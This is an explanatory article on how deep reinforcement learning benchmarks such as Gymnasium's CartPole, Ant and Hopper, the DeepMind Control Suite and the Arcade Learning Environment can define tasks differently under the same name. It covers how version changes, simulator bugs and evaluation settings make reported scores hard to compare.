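# Benchmark platforms for comparing deep reinforcement learning algorithms on the same task

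## What it means to compare two algorithms on the same task

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Deep reinforcement learning adds a neural network, so the program can work from inputs as large as the thousands of pixels on a game screen. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) cites successes such as systems that play Atari games from the screen image, master Go and beat professional poker players.

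Researchers publish new algorithms and variants of old ones faster than they can rank them by theory, so they mostly rank them by experiment. They train each algorithm on a simulated task and rank the one with the higher score first. This works only if the algorithms train on the same task, and a shared name is only weak evidence that two tasks are the same.

### The learning loop

Balancing a pole on a cart is a simple example of such a task. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documents the version in Gymnasium, the foundation's open-source library of tasks and the successor to OpenAI's Gym. A cart slides on a frictionless track and carries a pole on a free hinge. At each time step the learning program, or agent, receives an observation made up of four numbers, which give the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent outputs an action, 0 to push the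 cart left or 1 to push it right. The environment, meaning the program that simulates the cart and pole, then computes their new positions and returns a new observation and a reward of 1. This repeats until the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. The whole run is called an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. An episode that ends on step 31 has a return of 31, and the maximum return is 500.

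A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action from an observation. Training starts from an arbitrary policy, runs it for many episodes, and shifts it towards the actions that brought more reward.

During training, most algorithms maximise a discounted return rather than the plain sum of rewards. The discounted return is G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) argue in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that when the task itself has no discount, γ is a setting of the algorithm, and that researchers should report the undiscounted return.

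### The task as a mathematical object

The standard formal model of such a task is the Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, μ, R, T):

- S, the set of states. A state holds everything that determines what happens next.
- A, the set of actions.
- μ, the start distribution: how likely each state is at the beginning of an episode.
- R(s, a, s′), the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a.
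- T(s, a), the transitions: the probabilities of each next state after action a in state s.

The process is "Markov" because the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return over episodes that start from μ.

François-Lavet and colleagues include the discount factor γ in the tuple but omit the start distribution μ, while Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) do the reverse in *Gymnasium*. Omitting μ matters little in theory, because in a fully observed process one policy is best from every starting state. But a benchmark score is an average over the starting states that actually occur, so comparing scores requires μ in the definition.

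In a standard Markov decision process, the agent sees the state itself. A partially observable process adds a set Ω of possible observations and a function O that produces an observation from each state. Suppose the cart-pole agent received only the position and the angle. A pole leaning two degrees to the right might be falling or swinging back up, and the agent would get the same observation in both cases even though they need different pushes. It would need a memory, or several recent observations at once, to tell them apart. This makes the task harder, although its physics, reward and name are unchanged.

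### How an episode ends

An episode terminates when the task itself ends, as when the pole falls. It is truncated when a time limit outside the task cuts it off. For scoring, the distinction hardly matters. For learning it matters a good deal, because many algorithms estimate the value of a state, the discounted return still to come, and update that estimate from the next state's estimate:

target = reward + γ × (estimated value of the next state)

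After a termination, no more reward can follow, so the next state's value is 0 and the target is just the reward. After a truncation, the pole is still standing and more reward could follow, so the target must also include the estimated value of the next state.

With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, a policy that could balance the pole for ever has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 at every step. The time limit cuts the episode off at step 500. Code that handles the cut-off correctly computes a target of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, while code that mistakes it for a fall computes 1. At step 300, with the cart and pole in exactly the same position, the faulty code also computes 100. The four observed numbers don't include the time, so the network receives contradictory targets for situations it cannot tell apart and learns an inaccurate average, as Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) point out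 in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*.

Gym long used a single signal, "done", for both termination and truncation, and reported the cause separately. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* describes the resulting errors. Gym's developers checked the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022, and only one handled the difference correctly. From version 0.26, Gym returned two separate signals. The developers rejected designs that would have let old code run unchanged, because its users would never have noticed the mistake.

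Some time limits are part of the task. Pardo and colleagues construct an example with two states. In state A, the agent can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. B is a trap that gives a reward of −1 on every later step. In an episode of fixed length, the best plan is to stay in A and jump on the last step. An agent that cannot observe the remaining time cannot learn this plan, and its best policy is never to jump. When the limit is part of the task, the observation should therefore include the remaining time, and reaching the limit counts as termination. Towers and colleagues use a racing example to show how the choice between termination and truncation affects behaviour. If finishing the last lap terminates the episode, the agent may cross the line on course for a crash, since nothing after the line counts. If it truncates the episode instead, the agent learns to drive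 as though the race continued, and gives up some speed for safety.

Whether an event terminates or truncates an episode is partly the designer's decision. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives a robot going out of bounds as an example of truncation, but in the foundation's own cart-pole environment, the episode terminates when the cart runs off the track.

### Nine items that define a task

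In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) asks for every environment to have a written "contract" covering its observations, actions, rewards and rules for ending an episode, and treats the training budget and metrics as part of any result. Two studies' scores are comparable only if the studies agree on all of these, as well as on the starting state and the simulator version.

| Item | What a study has to fix | Gymnasium's CartPole-v1 |
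|---|---|---|
| Observation | Which numbers or pixels the agent receives, and how the code scales them | Four numbers, unscaled |
| Actions | The choices open to the agent | Push left or right with a fixed force |
| Start state | The range of starting conditions | All four numbers random between −0.05 and 0.05 |
| Reward | What earns or costs points | 1 per step |
| Dynamics and simulator version | The physics, and the exact release of the code | Gymnasium's built-in physics, label v1 |
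| Episode end | The conditions for termination | Pole beyond 12 degrees, or cart beyond 2.4 units |
| Time limit | The step at which truncation occurs | 500 |
| Training budget | How much experience the algorithm may use | Each study chooses |
| Scoring rule | How returns become one reported number | Each study chooses; Gymnasium registers a threshold of 475 |

Changing only the time limit can make scores on the same task incomparable. The limit is 200 steps in CartPole-v0 and 500 in v1. The cart-pole task in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) stops at 300, and *Emergent Models* (2026) uses 500 or 800 depending on the setting. A policy that never drops the pole scores the full limit, so a score of 200 is perfect on v0 but poor on v1. A low limit also hides differences between policies. With a limit of 200, a policy that would have failed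 at step 250 gets the same score as one that would have lasted for hours.

A task's reward can change while its name stays the same. Gymnasium's cart-pole has an optional setting that gives a reward of 0 for each step the pole stays up and −1 for the step on which it falls. The best possible return is then 0, and every failure scores −1, whether the pole falls on step 10 or step 499.

Users can also widen the range of starting positions when they reset the environment, and the label is still CartPole-v1. A larger change to the start produces what most people would call a different task. In DeepMind's *dm_control* (2020), the "balance" and "swingup" versions of cart-pole differ in whether the pole begins upright or hanging down. Starting with the pole hanging down also requires a different rule for ending episodes. In CartPole-v1, a hanging pole would break the 12-degree rule at once and end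 the episode with a return of 1, so the swing-up task in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016) ends instead when the cart moves beyond 3 units, with a penalty of 100.

The Farama Foundation's *Inverted Pendulum* is the same cart and pole in MuJoCo, a more detailed physics simulator. The agent chooses any force between −3 and 3, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. Until version 5 fixed the error, the code gave the reward even on the step when the pole fell, so every failed episode scored one point too many. One point in a thousand is harmless, but nobody could have found the error from the task's description.

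The environment leaves open the training budget and the scoring rule, which can change a score just as much. Suppose a study allows 100 training episodes. An algorithm that keeps dropping the pole after 20 steps collects 2,000 steps of experience, while one that already balances it to the 500-step limit collects 50,000. Patterson and colleagues recommend a budget in steps for this reason. The scoring rule matters when, for example, a run climbs to an average of 480 and then collapses to 100. Its best stretch gives a score of 480, its final policy gives 100, and an average over all of training falls somewhere between. *Natural Gradient Deep Q-learning* (2018) quotes the official criterion for solving CartPole-v0, an average of at least 195 over 100 episodes, but measures performance by the best 100-episode average, which ignores any later collapse.

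### Algorithm, implementation, environment, protocol

Papers tend to report a score as the property of an algorithm. Three other things produced it as well.

An algorithm is the learning method in the abstract. Six recur in published comparisons:

- DQN (deep Q-network) estimates the return that each available action will bring and mostly takes the highest; it made its name on Atari games in the Arcade Learning Environment.
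- Rainbow combines several separately published improvements to DQN.
- TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) adjusts the policy directly and limits how far one update can move it.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) aims at the same restraint with a simpler calculation.
- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains one network to estimate returns and another to output a continuous action, such as a force.
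- SAC (soft actor-critic) also pairs two kinds of network, and adds a bonus for keeping the actions varied.

DQN needs a finite list of actions, so in its plain form it can play CartPole but not Inverted Pendulum, where actions are continuous. DQN, Rainbow, DDPG and SAC store past experience and learn from it repeatedly, while TRPO and PPO learn from data the current policy has just collected. A tight limit on environment steps therefore tends to favour the four that reuse data, but a limit on computing time doesn't necessarily.

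Before running an algorithm, someone has to set its hyperparameters, such as learning rate and network size, and write the code. Patterson and colleagues reserve the term "fully-specified algorithm" for an algorithm whose hyperparameters have been set. The software libraries Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL each contain their own implementation of PPO, which includes details that a paper's equations leave open. Bista ranks one of these details, the continual rescaling of observations by their running average and spread, among the most influential. A programmer can put that rescaling in the learning code or in a wrapper around the environment, so one study may describe it as part of the method and another as part of the task.

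Environments with the same name can run different code. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a library for fast training on graphics processors with its own programming interface, also has an environment called CartPole-v1. When an episode ends, this version resets immediately and returns the first observation of the next episode. It stores the last observation of the old episode in a separate field, and an implementation that doesn't read that field will compute the wrong target after every truncation.

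The evaluation protocol covers the remaining choices: the budget, the effort spent on tuning each algorithm, the number of runs and the scoring rule. If a new variant beats its baseline (the established algorithm it is meant to improve on), the improvement can be attributed to the variant only when the other three elements match.

### Why the same experiment gives different numbers

Even with identical code, two training runs will usually differ, because training uses random numbers throughout. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the common sources of variation: the network's initial weights, the exploratory actions, the choice of which stored experiences to learn from, chance events in the environment, and arithmetic on graphics processors, which by default may not give identical results twice. Changing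 the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator, changes all of these except the last.

In most machine learning, the training data stay fixed while the model changes, but a reinforcement learning agent generates its own data. If the agents in two runs choose different actions early in training, they reach different states, collect different experience, and learn different weights, which lead to further differences in their actions. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a cascading effect. Patterson and colleagues compare it to nature and nurture, since two agents trained with the same algorithm start with different weights and then have different experiences. An algorithm therefore has a distribution of scores on a given task, and a single run is one sample from it. The distribution can be skewed or have two peaks, in which case the average may not match the score of any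 trained agent.

Fixing every seed and forcing the graphics processor to compute deterministically removes the variation between runs on a given machine. This secures what Nagarajan and colleagues call replicability, the ability to repeat an experiment exactly and get the same numbers, though the numbers may still change on a different processor or with another release of the underlying software. They define reproducibility as the ability to repeat an experiment with minor differences and reach the same qualitative result. An experiment can be replicable without being reproducible, because a lucky run with a fixed seed will give the same result every time its author repeats it, even if new seeds never match it. Exact replication is still useful then, because it lets an outsider rerun the original and look for what made it succeed.

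The terms "reproducibility" and "replicability" have no settled definitions. *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues, 2023) surveys the literature and recommends nearly the opposite usage, with "reproducibility" meaning that the original data and set-up give the same or similar results, and "replicability" meaning that new data or a different set-up leads to consistent conclusions. When a paper describes its results as reproducible, this may therefore mean only that its code will return the same numbers.

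## Two simulated robots whose definition changes with version and simulator suite

OpenAI released Gym in 2016 as a free collection of reinforcement learning tasks that share one interface. A program asks for an environment by name, and the code that exchanges actions, observations and rewards with it is the same for a pole on a cart and for a walking robot, so a researcher can often try an algorithm on a new task by changing one word. Gym's website had a scoreboard for each environment, where users could post their results. In the paper introducing Gym, Greg Brockman and his colleagues explained that they wanted the scoreboards to spread code and ideas rather than to start a contest, and they asked users to post a write-up from which others could repeat the result.

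The same paper guarantees that any change to an environment will raise the version number in its name, so that nobody compares scores from before and after the change.

In 2022 the volunteers who maintained Gym moved their work to a fork, a separately developed copy of the code, and named it Gymnasium. Gymnasium, developed by Towers and colleagues, kept the environment names and continued the version numbering, so the Ant-v2 of a 2018 paper and the Ant-v5 of a 2025 paper belong to one series. Its developers have often raised the number for quite small changes. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* record a new version of the CarRacing environment because completing the track now terminates the episode instead of truncating it, and a new version of the Taxi environment in April 2026 because its rain option had not worked as documented. The simulated robots are a harder case, since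 much of their behaviour comes from a separate program with its own version numbers.

### Ant's observation: 111 numbers, then 27, then 105

Gym's robots run in MuJoCo, the physics simulator that Inverted Pendulum also uses. Each robot consists of a model file that describes its body and code that turns positions and forces from MuJoCo into observations and rewards. In its announcement of version 5, the Farama Foundation estimates that hundreds if not thousands of papers have used these robots. It also says the models date from around 2012 and acknowledges that they are unrealistic compared with real robots.

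Six versions of the robots have appeared. Version 0 came with the first release of Gym in 2016, and version 1 soon corrected some configuration errors and raised the time limit to 1,000 steps. In 2018, version 2 moved to a newer release of mujoco-py, the software that connected Python programs to MuJoCo, and version 3 let users adjust settings such as the reward weights. Google DeepMind then bought MuJoCo, made it open source and published its own Python module for it. Version 4 switched to that module in 2022. Version 5 arrived with Gymnasium 1.0.0 in October 2024.

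Ant is a four-legged robot whose task is to run forward. According to the Farama Foundation's *Ant* page, it is 75 cm tall, weighs about 911 grams and has eight motorised hinges, two in each leg. At each step the agent chooses eight torques (turning forces) between −1 and 1.

In versions 2 to 5, the observation includes the same 27 numbers about the robot's posture and movement. Thirteen describe position: the torso's height, four numbers for its orientation, and eight joint angles. Fourteen describe velocity: three for the torso's movement through space, three for its rotation, and one for each joint. By default the observation leaves out how far the robot has travelled, so the policy can't depend on the robot's location on the track.

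Versions 2 and 3 added 84 numbers that describe contact. MuJoCo treats Ant as 13 bodies, the torso and three segments for each of its four legs, and counts the fixed world around the robot as a 14th. For each body, it can compute the external forces, such as the push of the ground on a foot, as three numbers for force and three for torque. That makes 14 × 6 = 84 contact numbers and 27 + 84 = 111 numbers in all.

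Version 4 dropped the contact forces by default, which left 27 entries. Version 5 restored the forces but excluded those on the world body, which had always been zero, so there are now 27 + 13 × 6 = 105 entries.

| Ant label and simulator | Numbers in the observation | Penalty for contact forces in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| v2 and v3, MuJoCo before 2.0 | 111 | Yes |
| v2 and v3, MuJoCo 2.0 or later | 111, of which the last 84 are always zero | In the formula, but always 0 |
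| v4, default settings | 27 | No |
| v4, contact forces switched on | 111 | Yes |
| v5, default settings | 105 | Yes |

A change in the number of inputs is easy to notice, because a network built for 111 inputs cannot take 27 and the program stops with an error. The change in the second row of the table is harder to notice, because the number of inputs stayed the same even though their contents were lost.

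### Eighty-four zeros under an unchanged label

On 20 June 2019, GitHub user pratikac reported in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that the last 84 of the 111 numbers in Ant's observation, which represent contact forces, were zero at every step of a test with random actions. These values were wrong, because the ground exerts a force on a robot standing on it.

Another user in the pratikac thread found the cause in MuJoCo's change log. Before version 2.0, the simulator calculated contact forces at every step. From 2.0 on, it skipped the calculation unless the robot model contained a force sensor or the program triggered it. Gym's Ant had no force sensor and its code didn't trigger the calculation, so the code read zeros instead of contact forces.

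Gym's definition of Ant had not changed, so its developers had no reason to raise the version number. But Ant-v2 gave the agent different observations under MuJoCo 1.5 and MuJoCo 2.0, with no error message. The rewards also differed, because they include a penalty on the same forces. The 2016 guarantee covered Gym's own code, and this change was in the simulator.

The zeros have little effect within a single training run. A zero input adds nothing to a neural network's sums, and ordinary training never adjusts the weights attached to it, so the network behaves as though it had 27 inputs. Comparisons between papers are affected more, though people in the thread disagreed about how much. The user tarod13 argued that comparing scores across MuJoCo versions was pointless, but that two methods tested on the same version could still be compared. DanielTakeshi replied with a case where readers would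 still be misled. One set of papers shows that algorithm X beats all earlier algorithms under MuJoCo 1.5, and a later set shows that algorithm Y beats X under MuJoCo 2.0, but X would still have beaten Y under 1.5. Each paper is sound, but a reader who assumes they all used the same task will wrongly conclude that Y has replaced X.

Both users have a point. If researchers testing a new algorithm rerun the baseline themselves, the faulty simulator affects both algorithms equally, and the comparison holds for that simulator. If they copy the baseline's score from an older paper, the comparison may not hold for any simulator. Readers can't tell from the environment's label which release of MuJoCo was used, since, as a third user noted, anyone could run v2 or v3 with either release.

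Humanoid, the human-shaped robot in the same family, had the same fault. In the GitHub thread *Observation in Humanoid/Ant-v2*, a user was puzzled by all the zeros, and one commenter called the matter "rather important" because contact forces are part of the reward and should stay the same across simulator releases.

In November 2019 Gym's maintainers chose the simplest response and restricted the optional MuJoCo installation to releases before 2.0, but the problem persisted. More than two years later, JamesKCS (2022), in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*, reported that all 84 entries stayed at zero through 10 million random steps under MuJoCo 2.1.0. JamesKCS found the advice to go back to the older simulator unattractive because, as far as this user knew, releases before 2.0 needed a paid licence and worked badly on computing clusters, and because the current instructions had people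 install 2.1.0.

By then the older releases had a free licence, and JamesKCS installed MuJoCo 1.5 and tried again. The forces came back. JamesKCS ran a million random steps, and 54 of the 84 force entries in Ant-v2's input varied while the other 30 stayed at zero. Six of those 30 belong to the world body, and the other 24 belong to the four leg segments attached directly to the torso, which apparently never touch anything.

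The fault also affected an attempt to rebuild Gym's robots in PyBullet, a free alternative to MuJoCo. According to a GitHub thread, the developer hoped to make the copy close enough that agents trained in MuJoCo would also run in it, and padded the observations with zeros to match the original length. A user suggested removing these entries, and the discussion traced them to the contact forces that MuJoCo 2.0 was returning as zeros.

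### What the contact forces are worth in points

Ant's reward at each step, in version 5 with default weights, is

reward = survival + speed − 0.5 × (sum of squared torques) − 0.0005 × (sum of squared contact forces)

The survival term is 1 while the robot is "healthy", meaning that its torso is between 0.2 and 1.0 metres above the ground and all the numbers in its state are finite. The speed term is the forward distance covered during the step divided by the step's duration of 0.05 seconds, which gives the speed in metres per second. The third term discourages violent movement. The last term is the contact cost, which disappeared along with the contact forces.

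Versions 2 and 3 have the same four reward terms, but the contact cost is always zero under MuJoCo 2.0 and later. Version 4 omits the contact cost unless the user turns on contact forces. Version 5 always includes it, though the user can set its weight to zero.

The missing contact penalty can be at most 0.039 points per step, or 39 points over a full episode of 1,000 steps. The code clips each force to the range from −1 to 1 before squaring it, so each of the 78 entries adds at most 1 to the sum, and 78 × 0.0005 = 0.039. If the 24 entries that stayed at zero in JamesKCS's test always do so, the limit falls to 27 points per episode. Gymnasium sets the threshold for solving Ant at a return of 6,000, and 39 points are 0.65% of that. The torque penalty can reach 0.5 × 8 = 4 points per step when all eight torques are at full strength, about a hundred times the maximum contact penalty.

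A return of 6,000 over 1,000 steps averages 6 per step. The robot earns 1 per step for surviving, so it has to run at more than 5 metres per second to earn the rest and cover its costs. Subtracting the contact cost from the score cannot by itself explain an algorithm's gain of several hundred points on Ant.

Nobody can calculate in advance a limit on how much the change in the observation affects learning, so only an experiment can show its effect. The forces might help, since they show the agent which feet are on the ground, but clipping makes them rather crude. The robot weighs about 8.9 newtons, so each foot carries a little over 2 newtons when the robot stands still on all four, and clipping reduces that to 1. The vertical force on a foot therefore works much like a switch, at 1 when the foot bears weight and 0 when it is in the air. Adding 78 such inputs to the 27 smoothly varying ones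 could also slow learning, because the network would have more weights to train.

### The experiment that changed two things at once

Gym's developers introduced version 4 in release *0.24.0*. They wrote in the release notes that users should expect the same training curves as in version 3, and that switching on Ant's contact forces had produced "significantly worse performance". They therefore left the forces off by default in version 4. Gym's documentation for Ant said more mildly that training with contact forces "can perform worse".

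In December 2022 Andreas Kallinteris, who later wrote the version 5 robots, objected that the experiment was wrong. Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default* reproduces the discussion. The switch in version 4 added the 84 force entries to the observation and the contact cost to the reward. The developers had therefore compared agents that differed in both inputs and rewards, but attributed the whole difference in results to the inputs. Rodrigo de Lazcano, the maintainer who had written version 4, agreed that the original justification was wrong, apologised, and promised to run the proper comparison that weekend. Neither the later announcement of version 5 nor the current Ant page gives a figure from such a test.

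Because the contact cost is capped, subtracting it can explain a gap of at most about 40 points per full episode between the two groups of agents in the old experiment. Any larger gap would have to come partly from the inputs, from the cost's influence on what the agents learned, or from chance differences between runs. The release notes don't state how big the gap was, so the effect of the 84 inputs on learning is still unknown.

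Version 5 replaced the single switch with two settings, one for including the forces in the observation and another for the weight of the contact cost. A researcher can now train four groups of agents, one for each combination, and measure the two effects separately.

The Foundation's announcement reports only one measured effect. Removing the constant world-body inputs, which carry no information, from Ant, Humanoid and a third robot, HumanoidStandup, made training with Stable-Baselines3's PPO 5 to 7% faster. This is most likely because a network with fewer inputs has less arithmetic to do. The speedup doesn't show that agents learn more from each step of experience.

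In the December 2022 discussion, both maintainers in the thread thought at the time that a note in the documentation would be enough and that a version 5 was unnecessary, because anyone who read the note would understand the difference. That is true of a careful user who is choosing settings today, but the note is less help to someone reading a paper that reports a score on "Ant-v4" without mentioning the switch.

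### Other corrections in version 5

When version 5 did appear, it repaired several errors that had been in the robots for years.

Earlier versions of Ant gave the survival reward even on the step when the robot fell, the same error as in Inverted Pendulum. According to the announcement, giving the reward only to healthy robots led to faster learning.

Another repair concerned Walker2d, a two-legged robot that walks in a vertical plane. Its left foot had a friction coefficient of 1.9 and its right foot 0.9, so the right one slipped more easily. Both now have 1.9. Algorithms trained on the older versions had to learn to walk with mismatched feet, which nothing in the task's description suggested. A third repair fixed a contact cost that had always come out as 0 in the same family of robots.

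Some errors were in the diagnostic information returned with each step. For Ant, the field for the torque penalty sometimes held the contact cost instead, and the reported position lagged by one simulation step. These errors do not change the return, but a researcher who used this information to analyse where a policy's reward came from would have got wrong answers.

The developers handled a simulator change better with Pusher, in which the agent has to push a block, than with Ant. Pusher's model file gave the block a lower density than air, and corrections in MuJoCo 3 made this mistake matter. The developers corrected the model in Pusher-v5 and disabled Pusher-v4 for MuJoCo 3 and later, so anyone who tries that combination gets an error, whereas Ant's users got zeros.

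Raising the version number means that somebody has to keep the old versions running. De Lazcano noted in 2022 that the project retained versions 2 and 3 so that people could reproduce past research. Both depend on mujoco-py, which no longer has a maintainer and was delaying support for newer releases of Python. In June 2025 Gymnasium moved both versions to a companion package, Gymnasium-Robotics. Rerunning an old Ant-v2 result therefore now requires Gymnasium-Robotics, mujoco-py and, for the contact forces, a release of MuJoCo from before 2.0.

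### What the label Ant-v5 leaves open

Two studies that report results on Ant-v5 in the same simulator can still have trained on different tasks, because the environment has many settings. A user can change every weight in the reward, the height at which the robot counts as fallen, the length of a step, and whether a fall ends the episode. One setting adds the robot's two ground coordinates back to the observation, which brings it to 107 numbers. Another removes the contact forces, which leaves 27, as in version 4.

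The user can also replace the robot. In its announcement, the Foundation recommends Ant-v5 as the starting point for any four-legged robot and demonstrates it with models of two real ones, ANYmal B and the smaller Unitree Go1. The examples change the model file, the permitted height range and the torque penalty, but they all still create an environment named Ant-v5, so the name identifies a task only together with the settings.

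EnvPool, a library that reimplements popular environments so that many copies can run in parallel at high speed, also uses these names. Its *Mujoco (gym)* page describes its Ant as following Gymnasium's versions 4 and 5 and lists 27 numbers in the observation for both, but Gymnasium's Ant-v5 has 105. For Humanoid, EnvPool lists 376 numbers for versions 4 and 5, while the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page gives 348 for version 5.

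This may be an error in the documentation rather than the program. EnvPool's page mentions a setting that restores the observation behaviour from before version 5, which would be pointless if its version 5 behaved like version 4. Printing the length of one observation would show which behaviour an installation has, and a study that trains on EnvPool's Ant-v5 should report that length with its scores.

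### Hopper in two suites

Unlike Ant, whose definition changed within one project, Hopper has separate definitions in Gym and in the DeepMind Control Suite, the set of benchmark tasks in DeepMind's dm_control package. Hopper is a one-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane and has to hop forward without falling over. It dates back to at least 2011, and both current versions run on MuJoCo.

Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, set out the differences before testing what they do to results.

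| | Gym's Hopper | DeepMind Control Suite's Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Joints the agent controls | 3 | 4, because the torso has an extra link |
| Reward per step | A bonus for staying upright, plus a bonus for forward speed, minus a small cost for large torques | Always between 0 and 1 |
| After a fall | The episode terminates | The episode goes on, with a reward of 0 while the robot is down |
| Highest possible return in 1,000 steps | Not fixed by the definition | 1,000 |

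The fixed reward range in the Control Suite makes returns easy to interpret, since a return of 400 is 40% of the maximum. In Gym, a faster hop always earns more, so a score means little without other scores to compare it with.

The rule about falls probably matters more for learning. If an untrained Hopper topples 50 steps after each start, Gym ends the episode there, so 1,000 steps of experience contain 20 upright starts, each with some reward for the time spent standing. In the Control Suite, the same 1,000 steps contain one start and 950 steps on the ground without reward, unless the agent finds a way to get up. For this reason, Voelcker and colleagues call the reward in the Control Suite's version effectively sparser.

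### Algorithms that change places

Voelcker and colleagues chose four algorithms of different kinds, each first published with results on Gym's version. SAC learns directly from experience. MBPO (model-based policy optimisation) trains a network to predict what the environment will do and uses the predictions to train SAC. ALM (aligned latent models) learns a compressed description of the environment, a predictive model and a policy together, using a single objective. DIAYN ("diversity is all you need") is designed to learn a varied set of skills without using the task's reward.

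The study tested the algorithms that learn from reward on three versions of Hopper: Gym's, the Control Suite's, and a modified Gym version in which a fall no longer ends the episode. The researchers used the third version to check whether early termination caused most of the gap. They plotted average returns across 30 random seeds, with 95% confidence intervals.

On Gym's Hopper, SAC solved the task, and the model-based methods MBPO and ALM did as well or better. On the Control Suite's Hopper, SAC struggled, and MBPO and ALM earned no reward. The choice of suite therefore determines whether the model-based methods look competitive with SAC. Each result comes from 30 runs, so an unlucky seed is not a plausible explanation. Voelcker and colleagues contrast this with ImageNet, the standard image recognition test, where models kept their ranking when other researchers collected a new set of test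 images.

In the modified Gym version, which removes termination, MBPO did badly, which fits the idea that falls are to blame, but SAC and ALM scored about the same as before. ALM can therefore cope with episodes that continue after a fall. Since it still earned nothing in the Control Suite, something else must be responsible in its case, and the extra joint and the different reward are the obvious candidates. The modified version keeps Gym's bonus for forward speed, so a Hopper on the ground may still earn some reward by dragging itself along, whereas the Control Suite gives it none. The study doesn't separate these factors.

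DIAYN's result is easier to explain. The algorithm trains a second network, the discriminator, to predict from the robot's state which skill it is performing, and rewards the agent for skills that the discriminator can identify. In the original experiments, on the version with early termination, this produced a range of hopping movements. Voelcker and colleagues repeated the experiment in the Control Suite and got 20 skills that were mostly motionless. In the eight that they illustrate, the robot goes straight into a pose and, in almost all of them, holds it for the rest of the episode. Distinct poses are easy for a discriminator to tell apart, and nothing in the Control Suite's version penalises lying still. In Gym, most such poses would count as a fall and end the episode, so the agent has to keep moving to stay distinguishable. The hopping was therefore partly a result of the rule about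 falls, though readers of the original paper would have credited it to the algorithm.

The two Hoppers differ in their observations, actions and rewards, so they are different tasks, and it isn't surprising that algorithms perform differently on them. Voelcker and colleagues accept this, but argue that such differences should not matter this much. Researchers care about Hopper only as a stand-in for a wider class of problems, and a method that works on one hopping robot ought to work on another with almost the same body and the same goal. If it doesn't, neither robot is a good stand-in for the class, which is why Voelcker and colleagues want researchers to study benchmarks as a subject in its own right.

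That answer is persuasive as a criticism of how papers generalise, but the experiments are weaker evidence about the algorithms themselves. The study took its hyperparameters from the original papers or their reference code, which used Gym's version, and kept the same settings everywhere. Voelcker and colleagues report that "moderate hyperparameter tuning" did not fix the failures of MBPO or ALM in the Control Suite, but a longer search might have. Some model-based methods do work on the Control Suite's Hopper: the more recent TD-MPC2 performs strongly there. The study left it out partly because its code would have needed substantial changes to handle Gym's early termination. The study therefore tests how algorithms developed on Gym perform in the Control Suite, but not how an algorithm developed on the Control Suite would perform on Gym's Hopper.

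## Atari games and the settings that studies do not share

Unlike Gym's robots, which changed when somebody edited their code, an Atari game stays the same because it runs the program from the original cartridge. Two studies of the same game can still give their algorithms different tasks, because researchers set up the layers of software between the cartridge and the algorithm in different ways.

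*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the platform that these studies share. The platform, ALE, runs games on Stella, an emulator that imitates the 1977 Atari 2600 console. For each frame, ALE passes a joystick action to Stella and returns the screen as a 160-by-210-pixel image. The joystick has nine positions, each with or without the button pressed, so there are 18 actions. The reward is the change in the game's score, and the episode ends when the game does.

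### One agent design for every game

Bellemare and colleagues wanted to measure general competence. They argued that a handful of tasks designed by researchers could not do this, because people adapt their methods to the tasks they know. Atari games are varied and hard enough to interest humans, and they were made by people outside the field who had no learning algorithm to promote.

The platform therefore came with a testing method, in which a researcher designs one agent and applies it to every game. The agent trains from scratch on each game, but its learning rule, screen processing and hyperparameters stay the same. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their agents on five games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and then tested them on 50 others drawn at random from 123 suitable titles.

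The results of DISCO, one of their five agents, show why they kept the two groups of games apart. Judged only on the tuning games, it would have looked like a decent general method. DISCO was designed to detect objects on the screen and learn from their positions and speeds. In Asterix, a tuning game, it scored 755 points, against 987 for the best of the five agents and 288 for random play. Its results dropped sharply on the unseen games. In Zaxxon it scored 70, while the best agent scored 3,365.

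Researchers began using deep learning on the platform soon afterwards. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the developers of DQN began with seven games, and in 2015 reported better than human-level play on 29 of 49. Later researchers copied many of DQN's settings, including how it turns game screens into network input. Most now report results on about 60 games, usually a standard list of 57.

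### From game screens to the network's input

The console draws 60 frames a second, and few algorithms see them all. Under the usual settings, one decision goes as follows:

1. The algorithm chooses an action, and the emulator repeats it for four frames. This is called frame skipping, with a frame skip of 4.
2. The software merges the last two of the four frames by keeping the larger value at each pixel. Some games draw an object only in every other frame, which human players never noticed because old television screens kept glowing for a moment. Without the merging, a missile could be missing from the picture.
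3. The software turns the merged picture into shades of grey and shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels.
4. It stacks this picture with the pictures from the three previous decisions. The network receives all four, or 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers.

If an episode begins at frame 1, the network's input after the fourth decision comes from frames 3, 4, 7, 8, 11, 12, 15 and 16, which span a little under a quarter of a second of play. The algorithm makes 15 decisions per second of game time, so the usual training budget of 200 million frames amounts to 50 million decisions, or about 38 days of continuous play.

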